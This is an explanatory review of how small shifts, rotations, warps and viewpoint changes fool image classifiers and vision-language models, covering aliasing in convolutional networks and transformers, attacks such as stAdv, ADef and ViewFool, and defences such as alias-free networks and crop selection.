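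The claim about depth rests mainly on the "verified" column, where ResNet-101 is 17 points ahead of ResNet-50. The two are level under attack, and ResNet-152 is no better than either. The large jump from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 is hard to attribute to depth alone, because the two pretrained models already differ by 14 points on untouched images. Differences in training could account for much of the ranking.

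All 18 models date from 2022 or earlier. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents a newer transformer built to handle shifts consistently. This model keeps more of its accuracy than Swin, ViT and other standard transformers under worst-case shifts that imitate camera movement.

### The same failure outside classification

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026), a study from the aircraft industry, repeats the comparison between searches on a system that locates an aircraft during landing. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. The system outputs a position instead of a label, so Theau and Ducoffe counted a failure when the computed position was more than 1,000 metres from the true one.

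One experiment rotated 100 images by up to 30°, as if the aircraft were banking, and filled the borders by reflection. The gradient search used AutoAttack's version of PGD, applied to the angle. It did no better than random sampling, and did worse when the attacker could also change the contrast. GeoRobust found the most failures at every range of angles, and at the most extreme setting it caused failures on almost every image. With rotations of up to 10° and moderate changes of contrast, the median position error under the gradient search levelled off at around 500 metres, while under GeoRobust it passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image.

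The gradient search needed a differentiable substitute for the usual solver, which could have put it at a disadvantage. On 1,000 images, Theau and Ducoffe found similar median errors for both solvers, 6.8% and 5.9% of the distance, but the substitute produced more extreme outliers.

GeoRobust's guarantee is less well justified here than in classification. It requires the error to change gradually with the angle, but the error jumps when the network switches to a different candidate runway or stops detecting the runway, which Theau and Ducoffe count as a fixed error of 5,000 metres. They left out shifts because of such jumps. They also report that GeoRobust narrows the search area by more than 80% within ten rounds, and they describe the discarded regions as safe. That description is too strong, because the algorithm may return to any region it has passed over and find a failure there.

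## Why can a one-pixel shift change the answer, and do large models still have this weakness?

A one-pixel shift changes the answers of many convolutional networks, even though it is too small for a person to notice and the networks should in principle ignore it. This happens mainly because the networks discard part of their intermediate results to save computation. Some loss of accuracy is less surprising after a 30° rotation, which produces a picture unlike most of the training images.

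### Keeping every second value

A convolution computes each output value from a small neighbourhood of input values, using the same weights everywhere. For example, a filter might subtract from each pixel the one to its left, in a row of eight pixels with a bright bar, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Many networks then set negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. The output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the bar's left edge. If the bar moves one pixel to the right, so does the 1, and the other values stay 0. Convolution therefore commutes with shifts, meaning that shifting and then filtering gives the same result as filtering and then shifting. If the network ends by adding up all the values, a step called global pooling, it gets 1 in both cases.

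Most networks keep only every second value in the row, which is called subsampling, or a stride of two. Counting from 0, the network keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, including the edge response at position 2. After the shift, the response is at position 3, so the network discards it, although the bar is still in the picture.

The table shows the same row with and without a low-pass filter, which replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

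| | Bar in place | Bar one pixel to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every second value | 0, 1, 0, 0 (sum 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) |
| Filter output, blurred | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every second blurred value | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 (sum 0.5) | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0 (sum 0.5) |

With the blur, the sum no longer depends on where the bar is, but the individual values still do. A later layer that responds only to values above 0.3 would react to the first row and not to the second.

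A row of eight values can hold waves with up to four cycles, but a row of four can hold only two. Subsampling from eight values to four turns the faster waves into slower ones instead of removing them, which is called aliasing. A wave with three cycles becomes a wave with one. The striped row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, a uniform white, but if it is first shifted by one pixel, it becomes a uniform black. The standard fix in signal processing is to remove the fast waves with a low-pass filter before subsampling.

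Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, worked out when subsampling does no harm. Let r(x) be a filter's response at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the network keeps. They call the response "shiftable" if interpolation from the kept values recovers all the others:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ).

B is a fixed curve that sets how much each kept value counts at a given distance. Summing both sides over all positions x multiplies each r(xᵢ) on the right by the sum of B over all positions, which is the same constant K for every i. So the sum of the full response equals K times the sum of the kept values. A shift moves the full response without changing its sum, so the sum of the kept values cannot change either. By the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, a response is shiftable exactly when the kept positions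 give at least two samples per cycle of its highest frequency.

Deep networks subsample repeatedly, and the subsampling factors multiply. Azulay and Weiss give a combined factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network. The architecture by itself guarantees an unchanged answer only if the image shifts by a multiple of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one shift in 3,600.

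### The first measurements

Azulay and Weiss were also the first to measure systematically how often a one-pixel change alters a network's answer. They took six pretrained ImageNet networks and 1,000 random test images and made pairs of pictures in four ways:

- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
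- They shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 × 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same, but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph's edges.
- They left the small photograph in place on the black background and enlarged it by one pixel.

For the three networks from the PyTorch library, moving the crop changed the top label for 6% to 7% of images, and moving the small picture on its black background changed it for 18% to 20%. The highest rate across all the networks and methods was close to 30%. Each image got one fixed change, with no search for a harmful one, so these are not worst-case rates.

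A label could change just because two labels were almost tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original top label changed. For the PyTorch networks, the average change was about 4 percentage points for the crops and 6 to 9 for the pictures on a black background. The change was much larger for some images, and a one-pixel shift sometimes took a network from high confidence in the correct label to almost none.

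They located the problem inside the networks by training a separate classifier on the output of each intermediate layer. A one-pixel shift changed the answers of classifiers trained on early layers less than 5% of the time. The rate rose with depth, as expected if each round of subsampling adds some aliasing.

Training these networks on randomly cropped photographs didn't fully make up for this. Azulay and Weiss argue that random cropping teaches a network to ignore position only in images that resemble its training images. The higher failure rate for small pictures on a black background fits that argument, since such pictures are rare in ImageNet.

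### Blurring inside the network

Many convolutional networks subsample through max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) pointed out that max-pooling takes the maximum around every position and then discards most of the results. Only the discarding causes aliasing, so Zhang put a low-pass filter between the two steps.

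For example, max-pooling by pairs turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row cyclically by one place changes the result to 1, 1, 1, 1. If the network instead takes the maximum at every position, blurs with the filter from the table and then keeps every second value, it gets 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. These two results are closer to each other than the max-pooled ones and have the same sum, but they still differ.

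*Frequency Pooling* (2021) argues that Zhang's filter reduces aliasing without eliminating it. In the example, the filter still passes 15% of a three-cycle wave, which the shorter row cannot represent. Eliminating aliasing requires removing every wave above the shorter row's frequency limit, for instance by deleting those components from the signal's Fourier transform.

Even perfect filtering before each subsampling step leaves a second source of aliasing. Setting negative values to zero puts sharp corners in a smooth wave, which adds frequencies that may be too high for the grid to represent. The alias-free convolutional network (AFC), published in 2023, replaces this operation with a polynomial. It interpolates its intermediate results onto a finer grid before applying each polynomial, then filters them and returns to the original grid. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, and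 higher powers have similar limits, so a fine enough grid can represent everything the polynomial produces. The network's output is therefore provably unchanged by cyclic shifts, even those by a fraction of a pixel.

Another approach, adaptive polyphase sampling, chooses which values to keep based on the image's content. In the example with the bar, the network could keep whichever set of positions, even or odd, contains the larger values, preserving the edge response in both cases. This gives perfect consistency for whole-pixel cyclic shifts, but not for fractional ones, which change the values themselves.

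### Patches subsample too

A vision transformer has no max-pooling, but it subsamples the image drastically by dividing it into patches. The network converts each patch, typically 16 × 16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a token. As *Alias-Free ViT* explains, this is the same as applying a convolution everywhere and keeping one position in 16 along each axis. A one-pixel shift replaces a column of pixels in every patch, so every token changes. Only a shift by a whole number of patches would preserve the tokens' contents. Even then, most transformers add a code for each token's absolute position, so the same contents would be combined with a different code.

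The next step, attention, mixes information between tokens. It uses softmax to turn the similarities between tokens into positive weights that add up to 1. Softmax interferes with fractional shifts in the same way as ReLU does in a convolutional network. The alias-free transformer instead multiplies feature channels together and sums over all tokens. By the Fourier shift theorem, a shift changes the phases of both channels by the same angle at each frequency, and the two angles cancel in the product. The transformer also replaces the single large subsampling step with several small ones, each with its own filter.

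In a worst-case test over cyclic shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, this model's ImageNet accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 81.8% without shifts. The ordinary transformer it was based on fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. But training took 487 hours instead of 69 on eight graphics processors, mostly because Fourier transforms run slowly on that hardware.

### A camera that turns slightly

The guarantees for these networks cover only cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. When a real camera turns slightly, new scenery enters on that side instead. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested how well networks handle this realistic kind of shift.

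The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images, chosen so that the object remained in view throughout. Each image was 256 × 256 pixels, and the network received a 224 × 224 crop. Moving the crop window by 1, 3, 5 or 9 pixels shifted the input. The models included DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, and OpenCLIP, trained on two billion image-caption pairs.

Shifman and Weiss measured two kinds of failure. In the first, a shift changes the predicted label. In the second, it changes the image's nearest neighbour, which is the image with the closest representation among 1,300 of the same class. The representation is the list of 512 to 2,048 numbers from which the model computes the label, and other software often uses it directly, for instance to find similar pictures. The table gives the share of images whose label or nearest neighbour stays the same under every shift up to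 the stated size.

| Model | Accuracy | Label, 1 pixel | Label, 9 pixels | Neighbour, 1 pixel | Neighbour, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 69.8% | 46.3% | 10.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 89.8% | 75.2% | 59.2% | 21.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 65.6% | 29.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 65.3% | 57.0% | 22.2% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 62.4% | 26.9% |
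| AFC | 74.9% | 97.3% | 87.7% | 89.8% | 55.0% |

(The accuracy of OpenCLIP comes from a nearest-neighbour classifier and that of the others from a trained one, so the two are not comparable.)

An attacker limited to one-pixel shifts can change DINOv2's label for about one image in 15 and its nearest neighbour for more than one in three. A random one-pixel shift does less damage, leaving the label unchanged 97.6% of the time and the nearest neighbour unchanged 84.8%.

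The nearest-neighbour test is strict because several of the 1,300 pictures of golf balls may be almost equally close, and a tiny change in the representation can reorder them. A failure matters for image search but need not mean that the representation has changed much. Networks can still do well on the test. AFC builds on ConvNeXt-T, and its alias-free design raises from 59.2% to 89.8% the share of nearest neighbours that stay the same after the shift.

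Large training sets do not seem to explain the better scores. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network that Shifman and Weiss list as trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, does about as well as DINOv2 on both tests, and its small lead is within the error expected from 1,000 images. AFC fails on some realistic shifts because its guarantee doesn't apply when new content enters the frame. As the shift grows, the probability DINOv2 assigns to the correct label rises and falls at regular intervals, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to the patches.

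### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss's own fix changes only the network's input. Their method scores every 140 × 140 crop of the 224 × 224 image and classifies only the highest-scoring one. If the image shifts by one pixel, the same crop usually still exists one position over, and it gets the same score because the score depends only on the pixels inside it. So the network receives exactly the same input and gives the same answer.

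The score doesn't need to find the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed filter of random numbers and takes the remainder after division, which makes the choice of crop effectively random but repeatable. The method fails only if the winning crop lies at the edge and drops out of the frame, or if a new crop enters with a higher score. Along each axis, a 140-pixel crop has 85 possible positions. Counting all one-pixel shifts together, there are 87, of which 83 are present in every shifted version. If the highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere, the same crop wins every time with a probability of (83/87)², or 91%. For an image n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the bound is

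((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

With Δ = 9 it falls to 42%. Actual results are better, because the network often gives the same answer for a different crop. The next table compares each model with and without crop selection, using the random filter. The last two columns give results for the worst one-pixel shift.

| Model | Accuracy | Label survives | Neighbour survives |
|---|---|---|---|
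| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% → 73.3% | 89.8% → 97.7% | 59.2% → 93.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% → 78.1% | 94.4% → 98.3% | 65.6% → 94.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% → 67.8% | 85.4% → 97.9% | 57.0% → 95.2% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% → 82.7% | 93.5% → 98.7% | 62.4% → 94.7% |

Crop selection lowers the accuracy of both ConvNeXt models by about five points, which is a lot to lose for four to eight points of label stability. Shifman and Weiss call the loss negligible, which is fair for DINOv2 but not for these models. Some loss is expected because the crop contains only 39% of the image. A larger crop would preserve more accuracy, but it would leave fewer positions to choose from and weaken the guarantee. Crop selection also helps less with larger shifts, raising ConvNeXt-L's label stability by only half a point at nine pixels.

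For cyclic shifts, the method can let crops wrap around the image edge. Every shifted version of an image then contains the same set of crops, so whole-pixel shifts never change the answer. DINOv2 keeps 83.9% accuracy with wrapped crops.

### Shifts in vision-language models

Later measurements mostly concern vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and answer in text. Usually, a vision transformer encodes the image as tokens, and a language model produces the answer from them.

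Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures cyclically to the left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels. In five open models, a single shift changed the answer in 4% to 8% of trials, and at least one of the eight shifts changed it for 11% to 24% of images. Commercial models were no more stable in a smaller test of 560 images, where at least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now several generations old. Even a two-pixel shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from yes to no when it was asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and its confidence varied widely with the size of the shift.

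On one benchmark, at least one shift changed the answer to 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the overall scene. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 88% of the answers that stayed the same under every visual change in the study were correct, compared with 79% of all answers. The model probably had low confidence in many of the unstable answers to begin with.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found almost the same rates in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Cyclic shifts changed 6.2% of its answers and affected 16.8% of images. Of about 28,000 shifted trials, 694 went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so average accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. A test that reports only average accuracy would miss nearly all of this instability, which an attacker could exploit by choosing shifts that turn right answers wrong.

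Wani and colleagues also measured how far a shift moves the model's internal representation of an image. On average, it moved by about 4% of the typical distance between the representations of two unrelated images. Since most shifts barely change the representation, a changed answer probably comes from an image that was already close to the decision boundary.

They conclude that larger models are no more stable than smaller ones. In the Gemma-3 family, for example, at least one change altered the answer for 47% of images with the 4-billion-parameter model and 67% with the 12-billion-parameter model. But these figures include images with a misleading instruction written across them, such as "Answer is X", and larger models may be more inclined to follow written instructions. The figures are therefore weak evidence about pixel shifts.

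*What DINO saw* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for the image encoders themselves. It tested DINOv2 on segmentation, the task of labelling every region of a picture, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. The score was 0.762 for the original pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a 90° rotation. The test undid each change on the grid of patch features before scoring. For shifts, this is exact only when the picture moves by whole patches, so the result is probably weak evidence about one-pixel shifts.

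### Recognising a rotated object and recognising a rotation

A vision-language model can fail on a rotated picture in two ways. It may fail to recognise what the picture shows, as a classifier can, or it may recognise the object but be unable to say that the picture has been rotated. The picture is an adversarial example, in the sense used for classifiers, only in the first case.

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of pictures. They asked the models to name the main object from a list of seven and, in a separate question, to say whether rotating the first picture could produce the second. In half of the rotation questions, the second picture was the first turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, so guessing would score 50%.

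| Model | Names the object, photos | Judges the rotation, photos | Names the object, sketches | Judges the rotation, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 77.7% | 96.5% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 50.3% | 96.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 64.6% | 96.0% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 92.7% | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 99.5% | 94.5% | 92.3% |

The open models do poorly on the second task, while GPT-5.2 almost solves it for photographs. On handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, GPT-5.2's score falls to 75.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 76.9%. Qiu and colleagues infer that the models rely on recognising familiar things and have little ability to process shape itself.

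Part of the failure is a bias toward answering no. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected every pair of photographs that didn't match, but it also rejected 99.5% of those that did. Showing models a worked example made them accept more pairs, both matching and non-matching. With a grid of rotated characters as a guide, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 87% of matching pairs in the Malayalam script, up from 2%, but the share of non-matching pairs it correctly rejected fell from 100% to 23%.

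The near-perfect scores for naming objects are weaker evidence than they look, because the model saw the upright picture next to the rotated one and could have named the object from the upright one alone. The list of objects also had only seven entries, including dog, guitar and house. When Rosenfeld and colleagues showed one picture at a time, a rotation of 30° in one direction or the other changed the answer for 14% to 30% of images in the open models and about 15% in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some answers, such as which way a car is facing, should change after a large rotation. But when Rosenfeld and colleagues separated out those questions and turned the pictures through a full circle, many answers to the remaining questions also changed.

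Models' inability to reason about a rotation may have little to do with vision. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on short strings that become other readable strings when turned upside down, as a 6 becomes a 9. Six of the models could read more than 93% of the strings in either position. When they saw only the original and had to predict how it would read upside down, the best model got 6% right. Models that received the string as typed text, with no image, were also much worse at predicting than at reading.

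## How do smooth warps and changes of viewpoint fool a classifier?

A rotation moves every pixel according to a single angle, while a warp gives each pixel its own small displacement, so it can bend one edge of an object without changing the rest of the picture. The attacker can therefore adjust thousands of parameters, and gradient searches, which do badly on rotations, succeed on nearly every image. A change of viewpoint has only six parameters, three for the camera's position and three for its direction, but it can alter the picture far more than a warp.

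### A displacement for every pixel

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a warping attack called stAdv. The attack assigns each pixel of the new image a flow vector (Δu, Δv) that points to the place in the original image from which the pixel takes its value. Together, these vectors make up the flow field. The places usually lie between pixels, so stAdv uses bilinear interpolation, as rotation attacks do.

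In a row of pixels with a sharp edge, such as 0, 0, 1, 1, the third pixel becomes 0.8 if it takes its value from a point 0.2 pixels to its left. That change of 0.2 is more than six times a per-pixel limit of 8/255, although the edge has moved by only a fifth of a pixel. The same flow vector leaves the fourth pixel at 1, because its left neighbour is also 1. Warps therefore change an image only where brightness or colour varies, and stAdv's largest displacements tend to lie along the edges of objects. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike.

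To find the flow field f, the attacker minimises

L_adv(f) + τ · L_flow(f).

The first term is the classification loss, the amount by which the target label trails the highest-scoring other label. If the scores are 7 for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for the target, frog, the loss is 5. Once frog leads, the loss is zero and the attacker gains nothing by pushing further. The second term is a smoothness penalty, which adds up the differences between the flow vectors of neighbouring pixels p and q:

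L_flow(f) = Σ √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ).

If two neighbouring pixels both move 0.3 pixels to the right, they add nothing to the penalty, but if one moves 0.3 to the left instead, their displacements differ by 0.6 and the penalty increases. The penalty discourages tearing and jitter but does not limit distance, so shifting the whole image any distance adds no penalty.

The weight τ controls how strongly the attack penalizes uneven flow. At τ = 0, the attacker can move neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which may look like noise. As τ rises, neighbouring pixels have to move together and the flow becomes smoother, but fewer flows can change the label without incurring too large a penalty. At very high values, the penalty rules out all but nearly uniform flows, which do little more than shift the whole image, so the attack fails on any image whose label a shift cannot change.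 Xiao and colleagues used τ = 0.05 for their main experiments. For some of their sample images, they searched between 0.0005 and 0.05 for the value that gave the least deformation.

### Finding a warp by repeated linear steps

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) adapts the noise attack DeepFool to search for warps. The attack must reduce the margin m, the score of the correct label minus the score of a chosen wrong one, to zero.

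For each pixel p, ADef computes how fast the margin changes as the content there moves. This rate, G(p), is the product of two gradients: the change in margin per unit of the pixel's value, and the slope of the image at that pixel. It has a horizontal and a vertical component. For small displacements d(p), the margin is approximately

m + Σ G(p) · d(p).

Many displacement fields bring this to zero. ADef takes the one with the smallest sum of squared displacements:

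d(p) = −m · G(p) / Σ |G|².

Suppose the margin is 0.5 and only three pixels of a single row matter. The first has a sensitivity of 2 and an image slope of 0.5, so G = 1.0. The second has a sensitivity of −1 and the same slope, so G = −0.5. The third has a sensitivity of 5 but lies in a flat area, so G = 0. The sum of squares is 1.25, and the displacements are −0.4, 0.2 and 0. They change the margin by −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5, as required. Although the classifier is most sensitive to the third pixel, that pixel doesn't move, because moving content within a flat area doesn't change the image.

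The network is not linear, so the margin after this warp usually isn't exactly zero. ADef recomputes m and G on the warped image and repeats until the label changes. It also blurs the field G with a Gaussian filter, which averages each vector with its neighbors to make the warp smoother. If the search stops exactly on the boundary, ADef enlarges the total warp by 10% or 20% to cross it.

### Success on ordinary networks

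Both attacks make networks without special training misclassify almost every image. In white-box tests with chosen target labels, stAdv succeeded on at least 99.95% of attempts against three MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10 it reached 99.6% against a small residual network and 98.8% against one with about a hundred times as many parameters.

Alaifari and colleagues accepted any wrong label on MNIST and aimed at the second most likely label on ImageNet. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly, and required that no pixel move more than three pixels. The table gives averages over the successful attacks.

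| Network | Success rate | Largest displacement (pixels) | L-infinity norm of the change | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first network | 99.9% | 1.20 | 0.75 | 7.0 |
| MNIST, second network | 99.5% | 1.08 | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 98.9% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 4.2 |

On ImageNet, the largest pixel displacement is typically just over half a pixel in an image 224 or 299 pixels wide. The change in pixel values is still about six times the common 8/255 budget. These displacements can't be compared directly with those of stAdv, because Xiao and colleagues report the size of their flows without a unit.

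Alaifari and colleagues also varied the smoothing. Their filter is not the same as stAdv's penalty, but it forces the same trade-off between smoothness and success. On Inception v3, with the width of the Gaussian filter in pixels, the results were:

| Filter width | Success rate | Largest displacement (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 95.9% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 86.7% | 0.96 |
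| 8 | 67.5% | 1.17 |

Smoother warps have to move pixels further to fool a classifier, and they succeed less often. The three-pixel limit may exaggerate the drop in success rate, since a very smooth warp of more than three pixels can still be hard to notice.

### Why gradients work for warps

A flow field for a 299 × 299 image has 178,802 parameters, two per pixel, whereas the rotation attack has three. With so many parameters, a gradient search over flow fields rarely gets stuck, as is also the case for pixel noise.

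A small shift or rotation is also a flow field, but its pattern is fixed, so its effects at different pixels partly cancel and it needs a larger step to change the margin by the same amount. In the three-pixel example, moving everything by 0.1 in the same direction changes the margin by 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.05. In a free warp, where each pixel moves in whichever direction lowers the margin, the same distance lowers it by 0.15. The gap widens with the number of pixels. If 10,000 pixels have effects of equal size and random sign, a uniform shift typically changes the margin by only about a hundredth as much as a free warp. Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph tend to have related effects, so the true gap is probably smaller.

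A free warp can therefore cross the decision boundary with a displacement so small that the gradient is still reliable. A rotation has to go much further, across peaks and dips where a gradient search gets stuck. The smoothing results fit this explanation, because a wider filter makes more pixels move together and restores some of the cancellation.

### Does a warped image still look the same?

stAdv's human test gives fairly good evidence that a warped photograph still shows the same object. Xiao and colleagues made 600 warped images from a set that resembles ImageNet. They showed each one beside its original for two seconds and asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which looked more realistic. In 2,740 answers from 93 people, the warped image was chosen 47.0% of the time, with a stated uncertainty of about two points. If people could not tell the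 images apart, the figure would be 50%, so they detected the warp slightly more often than chance. The test did not ask anyone to name the object, but a picture that looks about as realistic as its original after two seconds almost certainly still shows the same thing.

That evidence doesn't extend to small images. MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and the digits have thin strokes, so a displacement of more than one pixel can change a digit's shape. Alaifari and colleagues point out that some of their warped digits took on features of the new label, such as a 4 whose top had curved towards the shape of a 9. If a person would also hesitate over such a digit, the classifier's answer isn't clearly wrong. The near-perfect MNIST success rates may therefore include some images that aren't strictly adversarial examples.

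### Networks trained against noise

Adversarial training with PGD noise gives some protection against warps, but the two papers report different amounts. All networks in the next table were trained with L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The pixel attack in the ADef rows is PGD. In the stAdv rows, it is the better of the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest noise that produces a target label.

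| Warp attack | Network | Pixel attack succeeds | Warp succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADef | MNIST, first network | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| ADef | MNIST, second network | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| stAdv | MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 48.4% |
| stAdv | MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 49.8% |
| stAdv | MNIST, model C | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| stAdv | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 49.2% |
| stAdv | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 31.6% |

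ADef's second MNIST network and stAdv's model C have the same layers, and their results of 20% and 28% are not far apart, so much of the disagreement may come from the choice of network. The attacks also differ in that stAdv does not limit displacement.

Xiao and colleagues do not make clear whether they built these adversarial images on the defended networks or on undefended copies. In one ImageNet example, they clearly used an undefended network. They altered a picture of a cinema, using pixel attacks and warping, until an ordinary Inception network labelled it "missile", then showed the altered images to an adversarially trained version. That network labelled the images from the pixel attacks "cinema" but the warped one "missile". If the images behind the results in the table were also built on undefended networks, a direct attack on the defended networks would probably succeed more often.

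A filter that averages each pixel with its eight neighbours restored the correct label for 45% to 80% of stAdv's images, depending on the network. When Xiao and colleagues treated the filter as part of the network and attacked the two together, their success rate returned to nearly 100%.

Training on warps worked less well than training on noise. Alaifari and colleagues trained both of their MNIST networks on ADef's images, and ADef still fooled one network on 54% of images and the other on 45%. PGD fooled both on every image. One likely reason is that ADef stops as soon as the label changes, so the network learns little from its images, which are only just misclassified, while PGD raises the loss as far as its budget allows. PGD's budget of 0.3 is also large enough to cover much of the change that a slight warp makes to a pixel at the edge of a stroke. Alaifari and colleagues wanted similar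 tests on ImageNet before drawing a firm conclusion.

Later attacks warp only part of the image's content. *SSTA* (2023) uses a mask to confine the warp to the salient region. *STBA* (2024) warps only the image's high frequencies and estimates gradients in a black-box setting.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

Warping a photograph cannot reveal parts of an object that the camera didn't capture, such as the underside of a bus. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested changes of viewpoint by rendering detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, mostly vehicles and street objects, against a plain background. Inception v3 classified 83% of the renders correctly when the objects were shown in ordinary views. When the objects were placed and turned at random, it classified the median object correctly in only 3.1% of renders.

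That figure overstates the gap between the classifier and people, because a person might also fail to recognize the object in some of these renders. The object's centre always stayed in view, but its distance from the camera ranged up to at least 28 units, compared with 4 to 8 in the ordinary views. At the farthest distances, the object appears less than a third as tall as in the most distant ordinary view, and at the nearest, it can overflow the frame. The classifier was correct mostly when the object was close to the camera.

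In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses the network had classified correctly and replaced one of the six parameters with random values. Changing the pitch (tipping the object forwards or backwards) caused errors 83% of the time, and changing the sideways position did so 42% of the time. For a typical object, the smallest change found to cause an error was about 8° of pitch, 9° of roll or 10° of yaw. A person who can name an object would almost certainly still recognize it after a further tilt of 8°, so these are much clearer cases of adversarial examples than those in the first experiment.

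Alcorn and colleagues tried to make the network give particular wrong labels, chosen from those that random poses had already produced. Random search succeeded in 78% of trials and gradient descent in 92%. The gradient descent estimated each slope by changing one parameter slightly and rendering again. So gradients can help even with only six parameters, provided that a random search first supplies a good starting point, as it did in every trial. Gradients from a differentiable renderer were noisy and succeeded in only 32%, although the setups were not quite comparable.

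Nearly all the poses that fooled Inception v3 with high confidence also fooled two other classifiers, with a median rate of 99.9% for AlexNet, an older network. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of random poses, so its transfer rate shows little except that it fails on almost any pose. Training AlexNet on the rendered poses cut its error on the same 30 objects to 6.7%, but its error on seven new objects of the same kinds was still 89.2%. The network had learned how the training objects look from all sides, and little of this carried over to another bus or car.

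These failures also occur with real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 internet photographs that Inception v3 had misclassified, and reproduced their poses with the 3D models. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renders based on photographs of unusual poses.

### Searching for a bad camera angle

In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) searched for viewpoints from which a photograph of a real object would fool a classifier. They first took 100 pictures of an object from different sides and used them to train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that predicts how the object looks from any position. They could then try new viewpoints without a camera. They limited the angle and distance to try to keep the object recognisable.

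A single best viewpoint would be fragile, because nobody can place a camera exactly, and a flaw in the NeRF might be what fools the classifier. ViewFool therefore looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints. It describes the region by a bell curve over the six camera parameters and maximises

average loss over the region + λ · entropy,

where the entropy grows as the region gets wider. In each of 100 rounds, ViewFool draws 50 viewpoints, renders and classifies them, and moves the curve towards those with higher loss. This takes only queries to the classifier. Computing gradients through the renderer would have needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory for one 400 × 400 image.

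Dong and colleagues tested 100 synthetic objects. The table gives the share of images that the network misclassified. This includes images of objects that the network also gets wrong from ordinary viewpoints, where its error rate is about 20%.

| Viewpoint | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 48% |
| Worst found, shown by the NeRF | 98% | 92% |
| Worst found, shown by the original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

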